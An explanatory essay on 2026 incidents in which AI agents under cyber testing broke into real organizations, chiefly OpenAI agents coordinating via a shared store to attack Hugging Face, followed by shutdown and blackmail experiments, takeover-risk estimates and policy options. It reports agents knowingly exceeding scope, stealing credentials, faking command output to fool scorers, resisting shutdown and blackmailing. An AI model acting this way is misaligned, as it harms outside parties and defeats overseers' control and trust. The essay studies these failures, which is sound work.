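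Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. An agent stuck on one of these tasks could still install software from an internal store that all the agents shared, and on July 8 one agent used the store to leave a message asking the others for ideas. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the resulting message board. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

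Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their records and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had not installed one.

Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to read private files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

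The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took passwords and some internal data. They went from one server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, though METR could not establish why, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

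Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alarm about agents attacking its own systems led it to the stolen passwords.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 percent as mainly aimed at understanding or reaching the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly aimed at getting answers or other agents' records. METR did not check the labels closely, and most of the agents mentioned both aims. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for answers more.

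Either way, the agents were trying to get a better score, and damaging Hugging Face would not in itself have helped them do that. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the incident told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is the same problem as the gardener with the bucket on its head, but here the agents pursued their score through another company's systems.

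The agents understood what OpenAI had authorized. In their written reasoning, they often described the attack as outside the task, and METR found no agent that concluded otherwise. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it regarded this as manipulation. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

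Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. The same calculation that leads an agent to protect itself from shutdown can also lead to this behavior, though the two look like opposites. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their results, so they had little left to protect. One described its stake as "maybe already near zero". The calculation doesn't explain why they helped the others, though OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents.

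The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, and in at least 96 of the records, about 7 percent, an agent faked the output of some of its commands. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks. They tried to mislead people much less often, although they gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face.

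### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the same software store, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed this around the end of the month. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

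On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. The responders took the store offline, replaced it and fixed the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by July 8.

People at OpenAI saw the behavior weeks in advance but did not recognize how serious it was, and their eventual intervention failed. Speed was not the main obstacle at that stage, but it mattered more during the attack itself, which ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

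Training contributed to the behavior. In one exercise OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to tamper with surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

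The outside investigation was independent but narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at records from July 7 onward. They could not run the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how well its safeguards worked and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern.

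There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in, to read it. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that a malicious change with a false description was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had.

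### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest case dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organizations it managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

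The models had instructions to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, they did have access. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it carried on every time.
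- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had no connection with the test, it stopped.

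Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing the assigned task under a false belief. That is fair for most of what they did, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued. The newest model stopped, which is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three unplanned cases. The hazard premise doesn't depend on whether the cause was misalignment, because an obedient agent that misunderstands its surroundings can still break into a stranger's database.

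### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI tests AI models for the British government. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gives the models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what people might misuse them for. Between July 25 and 28, agents attempting two of its hacking challenges acted against real people and organizations. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

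Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to get code accepted into a real software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI noticed the activity through unusual network traffic, ended the tests and carried out its own investigation. It knows of no harm to anyone.

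AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behavior against a real person without being specifically told to. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI also acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behavior. Because the agent had no explicit limits, this is weaker evidence of disobedience than the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke a clear rule.

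### Experiments on shutdown and conflicting instructions

Incidents happen under conditions that nobody chose. Experimenters can repeat a situation many times and change one thing.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of easy math problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could keep going by disabling the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

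Researchers at Google DeepMind then reran the test with a clearer prompt, which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. All three models they tried, including o3, stopped resisting. When the researchers removed the conflict and simply asked the models to shut themselves down, the models always complied. This fits the explanation that an agent resists shutdown to finish its job, and is evidence against a general drive to survive. In Palisade's later tests, some newer models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions, so clear wording is not a complete solution.

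In a harsher test the same year, Anthropic had a model manage email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced that to 37 percent. Anthropic had written the story to leave the model few other options, so neither figure predicts what would happen in an ordinary office. In another version, the model blackmailed him in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. This is some evidence that models behave better when they recognize a test.

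After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems while taking ExploitGym. With the prompt and software from OpenAI's commercial products, the rate was less than a hundredth of the rate with the sparse prompts that researchers use. OpenAI describes this result as preliminary. It also found that an agent was more likely to join the message board if its task was hard or it had more room to reason.

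Instructions made a large difference in all of these experiments, so companies can benefit from writing them carefully. But the protection is lost when someone leaves the instructions out, as OpenAI did in July to get a better measurement. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't necessarily reduce the damage by the same factor, since it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the passwords.

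### Rehearsal for a takeover, or badly secured software

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three lectures in a personal capacity on why AI might try to take over. According to the introduction to the lectures on 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face case followed "almost the same arc" as a takeover attempt would. The agents found one another, organized, gained access to one system after another, and ended up controlling the computers running their own test. But they did not treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

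The summary attributes the behavior to training that rewards high scores, and adds that penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. His estimates of takeover risk are correspondingly high. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot".

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal that month gives a very different account of the same events. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, and say they have no special expertise in AI. They write that the agents used tactics learned in training, many of which human hackers have used for decades. They also say that OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured environment, and switched off its standard safeguards. The writers see little evidence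 that the agents acted of their own volition. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and think the more pressing danger is what people will do with powerful software.

Both sides agree that training rewarded cheating and that the agents carried the habit into new situations. They disagree about what this habit will lead to. The agents already treated automatic security checks as obstacles, and someone who shares Christiano's view will think they could easily start treating people the same way. A skeptic can point out that the agents had days to do so and hardly ever did.

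The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people use the word both for models that follow harmful instructions, such as a request for a bioweapon, and for models that disobey harmless ones. Some writers do use it that loosely. But in the narrower sense defined earlier, helping a user build a bioweapon on request is mainly misuse, while breaking into Hugging Face to pass a test is misalignment.

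The writers have better support for their claim that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. Every prominent case happened in training or testing. That is reassuring for customers but less so for everyone else, because Hugging Face was not taking part in any test.

If the skeptics are right, cases like these should become rare once developers secure their test environments, remove the impossible tasks and keep the safeguards on. The remaining cases should look like ordinary hacking and do limited damage. On Christiano's view, the same fixes would help for a while, but the behavior should return in more capable models and become harder to spot, with agents hiding things from people as well as from scorers.

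The evidence since July doesn't distinguish well between the two readings. If Christiano is right, we should expect recurrences like the one that led OpenAI to pause training in September, after it had tightened its security. But that model was still in training, when the skeptics also expect trouble. They would find it much harder to explain an agent in a well-secured commercial product deliberately deceiving its supervisors. Several years of growing capability and wide use without such a case would be equally hard to reconcile with Christiano's reading, provided that people were looking for one.

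### Why these cases don't give a rate

The hazard premise requires only that serious harm be possible, however often it occurs, so one well-documented case is strong evidence for it. The agents did limited damage at Hugging Face, but they had enough control over its servers to do far more, and nobody at OpenAI was in a position to stop them.

To work out how often agents misbehave, one needs to know how many times they did so and how many times they had the opportunity. Lists of incidents include only some of the misbehavior and don't count the opportunities. The rate also depends heavily on what one counts. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents were attackers, which is a few percent at most, but among the message board's established users the share was over 90 percent.

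Anthropic's count is the most complete, at 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But it doesn't include the number of runs in which a model came across a real organization's systems and left them alone. Without that number, we can't tell whether the models nearly always held back or attacked at every opportunity. AISI counted 10 runs in 122, or 8 percent, but those 122 runs came from two challenges under deliberately permissive conditions, and one model was responsible for most of the incidents.

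Disclosure dates are also a misleading guide to when incidents happened. Three organizations reported break-ins or attempts within about two weeks, but some of Anthropic's cases were months old by then, and the company found them only because OpenAI's disclosure had led it to look. Similarly, a year with few disclosures could mean that agents had improved or that nobody was reading the records.

A usable rate would require developers to publish all their runs of a given kind, including the uneventful ones, along with the instructions, the safeguards and the number of real opportunities to do harm. The rate would still apply only to the models and settings they had tested. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it to misbehave. METR's agreement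 with OpenAI covered neither question.

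## How likely the danger is, and what it would be reasonable to do

The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can get out of control, but not how likely a catastrophe is. People try to estimate that likelihood either by dividing the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by asking experts for a number.

### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true.

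| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build and afford capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
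| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the steps.

This method helps people find out where they disagree. If the last few years have confirmed the first two premises, both become 100 percent and the overall estimate rises to about 10 percent. If the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, has only a 10 percent chance of being true, Carlsmith's original estimate falls to 1.3 percent. He found this premise hard to judge because he expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before release but didn't know how often a system would hide the problem. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

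Splitting a claim into many steps can make the total probability too low. People rarely put more than 90 percent on any statement about the future. At 90 percent each, six steps give 53 percent and twenty give 12 percent, however strong the case for each one. It is also hard to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. The fifth premise assumes a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Control has probably turned out to be harder in that world than most people now expect, so an estimate based on today's world would be too low. The product also omits other routes to the same disaster, for which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two.

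The opposite mistake is to judge a story as one event when it requires several. For "an AI escapes onto the internet and takes over" to come true, the AI has to get out, find computers to run on, pay for them, avoid detection and defeat whoever tries to stop it. If each of those steps has a 70 percent chance, the whole story has a 17 percent chance. Carlsmith tried to guard against both mistakes by restating his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

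The estimate also depends on which outcome someone splits into steps, because an outcome presented as a long chain of steps tends to look unlikely. If avoiding disaster requires six things to go right, and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of disaster is 47 percent.

### What researchers estimate

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at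 25 percent or more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median in the 2023 survey was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median later doubled, but that probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. Many people answer such questions with a round number, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose by only about two points.

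Only 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more eager to reply. On the other hand, the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. All the answers predate the 2026 break-ins. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

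The answers also depend on the wording, which is a harder problem. Researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years in the previous survey.

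Self-selected groups can give very different answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was 50.5 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01 percent (LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) and warns that people mean different things by "doom".

Some alarming headlines also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Carlsmith estimates Hurricane Katrina cost. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the estimated chance of human extinction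 from AI this century was about 3 percent.

### Which steps they doubt

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree about the danger from AI. It asked 22 people, some worried about AI and others skeptical, to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much during the study. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

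The two sides were much closer in their forecasts for the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe and widespread harm over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. So a large part of the dispute was about how soon the danger would arrive and how much time people would have to prepare.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on the Institute's current panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

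Some of this panel's figures are easy to misread because they are predictions of what the panelists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After a critic objected, the Institute corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to judge that progress had been rapid. Someone certain that progress would be slow could give the same answer if they expected 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid.

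Christiano's timeline is far shorter. In September, he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano, 2026). In November, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. If all of the danger comes from superintelligence, these figures imply that a takeover is more than 30 percent likely once superintelligence exists.

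He gave a still higher figure in his lectures that month. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports him as saying that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". This is consistent with the 10 percent, which covers only one year and allows for some caution. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge and nobody can stop them. That need not mean extinction, though he thinks many people would probably die.

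According to Zvi's summary of the interview, Christiano had become more worried since September because AI systems had done unexpectedly well at research in mathematics and computer science, and because reports from Anthropic and METR suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the past six to twelve months. This is evidence for Carlsmith's first premise, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would seek power or succeed in getting it.

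Zvi suspects that many people doubt a later step, the claim that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could grow beyond recovery if the agents were far more capable. He thinks it could, but he says it might not if, for example, the agents got their high score and stopped trying to control anything else, or people noticed while they could still undo the damage. Someone who doubts this step can accept everything the 2026 incidents showed and still give the danger a low probability.

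### Whether the numbers are worth having

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10 percent sounds scientific although no data support it. Her example is a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10 percent "within the next decade". A few lines later, her article describes this as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shows how easily people can repeat such a number without its original conditions.

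Christiano agrees about the lack of data. He told his audience that there is no quantitative model and no class of similar past events that would show whether the risk is 10 percent or 50 percent, so any figure is an opinion. The Breakthrough Journal article adds that focusing on extinction distorts priorities. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

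These are good reasons not to treat a survey median as a measurement, but people still need estimates. A company that releases a system is betting that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a number. Carlsmith gives figures because phrases like "significant risk" hide disagreement, and Christiano's phrase "high risk" could mean 5 percent to one listener and 60 percent to another. For many decisions, it is enough to know whether the risk is above some threshold, which is much easier to judge than its exact size.

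### When waiting is worth it

Delaying the release of a system is worthwhile when

cut in the probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the delay

If the loss would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the loss by more than one percentage point. Cutting it from 10 percent to 8 percent would prevent twice as much expected harm as the delay causes, while cutting it from 10 percent to 9.5 percent would prevent only half as much.

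If the risk is 0.12 percent, as the skeptics estimate, this delay would not be justified even if it eliminated the danger. At the survey median of 10 percent, the delay would have to remove more than a tenth of the risk to be justified, and at the worried group's 20 percent, more than a twentieth.

The ratio of 100 is only an example. About 60 million people die each year. If the delayed systems would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill the more than 8 billion people now alive, well over 1,000 times as many, so the delay would be justified even if it cut the risk of extinction by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. By this rule, even some of the skeptics should favor a year's delay, provided it removed most of the small risk they see. For smaller disasters, the rule can favor going ahead without delay.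 If a year's delay reduced world output by 1 percent, it would cost about $1.3 trillion, which is more than the damage from a trillion-dollar accident.

The value of the delay then depends on whether it leads to better control. The table assumes a starting risk of 10 percent and a loss 100 times as large as the one caused by the delay.

| What happens during the delay | Risk afterwards | Value of the cut, if the delay costs 1 |
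|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a much better method of control | 5% | 5 |
| They make slight progress | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| They learn nothing | 10% | 0 |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | 12% | −2 |

Nobody knows in advance which of these will happen. If the only possibilities are halving the risk and learning nothing, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of halving the risk is above 20 percent. The same test applies to each extension. Suppose the first six months remove four points of risk and another six would remove only a third of a point. The developer should then end the delay after the first six months, because a six-month delay does half as much harm as a year's delay and so has to remove at least half a point.

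Earlier accidents should make research more productive, because researchers can study real failures. Carlsmith calls these accidents "warning shots" but gives reasons not to rely on them. Recognizing a problem doesn't solve it. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some developers may also go ahead despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions continued to rise.

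According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That leaves a lot for research to improve, so a short pause may not be enough.

Christiano's case for slowing down now depends more on security. If a company built a dangerous system and held it back, a rival state might steal it, and the company would then feel unable to wait. A pause spent protecting models and research secrets could therefore be useful even if nobody learned how to control superintelligence, because it would make a later, more important pause possible.

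### Lost benefits and rivals

If capable AI is delayed, patients may die waiting for treatments it would have helped to discover, and poor countries may grow more slowly. But a rule against releasing more capable independent systems would leave existing ones in use, so people would lose only what the new systems would have added. Delay can also prolong other dangers, which is a reason to take Good's remark about human survival seriously. If capable AI would remove a 0.1 percent yearly chance of some equally bad disaster, each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk.

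Competition is a more serious objection to waiting. Suppose a careful company can halve a 10 percent risk of disaster by waiting a year, but waiting might let a careless rival release first, with a 20 percent risk. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of releasing first, waiting still lowers the overall risk, to 8 percent, and is worthwhile. If that chance is 40 percent, waiting raises the overall risk to 11 percent. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the delay, the company should wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 27 percent.

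People disagree about how high that chance is. Zvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up while the leading American companies pause, though he shares Christiano's concern about theft. He considers it impossible to protect a model from a determined state once the model is running on several cloud companies' computers. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano also acknowledges a risk in not using AI systems that other people and countries use. For instance, a hospital without AI defenses would be easier to hack. That supports using some AI for defense, which is compatible with delaying the most capable agents.

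### Six possible responses

The main proposals differ in what they would stop and in what has to be true for them to work.

| Response | What it would stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Research before release | Release of a capable agent before its developer has a known method of control | Developers judging their own readiness honestly |
| Licensing | Release without a regulator's approval | Regulators who can tell good evidence of safety from bad |
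| Non-agentic systems only | Capable agents, but not systems that answer questions | Nobody connecting a question-answering model to software that carries out its answers |
| Coordinated slowdown | Progress beyond an agreed pace | Rivals being able to check on one another |
| Ban | All development beyond some level | Nearly every capable country enforcing it for as long as it lasts |
| Handover to trusted AI | Human control, once people have good grounds to trust an AI | Evidence strong enough for a decision that may be irreversible |

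Research before release is the easiest measure to adopt, because a company can start on its own, but it is also the easiest to abandon when a rival gets close. Licensing would let somebody who doesn't profit from the release decide whether it happens, and would require the developer to present something like a safety case.

A draft bill in the U.S. Congress went partway toward licensing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the government would license private auditors and leading developers would have to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own rules. The June draft didn't require companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to one of the sponsors said the final bill would. In exchange, the bill would bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Federal auditing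 would probably do more for safety than a patchwork of state laws, but only if Congress gave the auditors real power.

Allowing only non-agentic systems, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, would preserve much of AI's value for science. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a few lines of ordinary software are enough to turn such a system into an agent.

A coordinated slowdown is aimed at the problem of rivals. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and according to ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators alone don't slow development, but they could help companies verify that the others are slowing down, and companies will hesitate to slow down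 together without that verification. A slowdown may have wide support among researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

The advantage of a ban is that nobody has to decide whether a particular system is safe enough. But a ban also gives up more of the benefits of AI than the other options, and it would probably get harder to enforce as cheaper chips and better algorithms put forbidden systems within reach of more people. It makes most sense to those who think control is decades away, or impossible.

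One option is to hand control to AI deliberately, on the view that people needn't keep it forever. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly, and he worries about systems that force it on them. Some plans already include a limited handover. Patel describes a hope that AI systems will work out how to align their successors. People would still need evidence that those systems are trustworthy, because without it they couldn't tell whether the systems' solution to the alignment problem was sound.

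### The law so far

American law relies mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators have passed a bill that adds outside audits. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it.

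### Who would hold the power

Strict safety rules could leave a few companies or governments in control of the most capable systems. A license that costs hundreds of millions of dollars would keep out small firms and universities. Enforcing a ban would require governments to monitor large computing centers, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. In the MIT study, experts named the centralization of power among their top three concerns almost as often as weapons and cyberattacks. It was also one of five risks they considered more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe even if people adopted cost-effective precautions.

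Releasing capable systems without rules could also concentrate power if one company pulled far ahead, so this objection mainly concerns how the rules are designed. Abuse would be harder with independent auditors, published standards, and limits that apply equally to public release and to internal use by companies and governments. The regulator also shouldn't profit from the companies it regulates. Transformer reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed having the government take stakes in major AI companies, which would give it a financial interest in approving their products.

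### Whether safety measures can backfire

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that safety measures can make matters worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but couldn't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

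1. At some point an AI system will fail badly, which they suggest could mean killing at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures, but it is presented as a puzzle about which premise to reject. It isn't applied to things like sterilizing surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

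Safety measures might prevent failure altogether, but they could still raise the expected number of deaths if a later failure would kill more people. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without the measures and 10 million with them, because it would come later. The measures would then reduce expected deaths only if they had more than a 99.9 percent chance of preventing any failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever be that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and requires precision, which causing harm does not.

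Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure comes. One objection is that this can also change when failures happen, and that uncertainty about the timing raises the expected harm if each year of delay adds more harm than the last. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of harm. One equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 has the same average timing but does 34 units of harm on average.

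The best reply is that the argument counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be 15 times as deadly. They agree, but respond that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely.

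An early disaster might help, but that undermines the case for leaving out safety measures. It could help by making people more careful or by making them stop developing AI. If more care only postpones the failure until AI is more dangerous, as the argument assumes, a disaster could help only by making people stop. But they could stop now, without waiting for thousands of deaths. So the argument supports a ban more than it supports carelessness, and Cappelen and colleagues mention banning some kinds of AI research as one possible conclusion.

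It also doesn't count against requiring companies to have control of a system before they release it, since that would delay the release until the protection was in place. It does count against measures that only hide small failures, such as penalties that teach a model to cheat less visibly, because a company that relied on them would go on to release more powerful systems with the same flaw.
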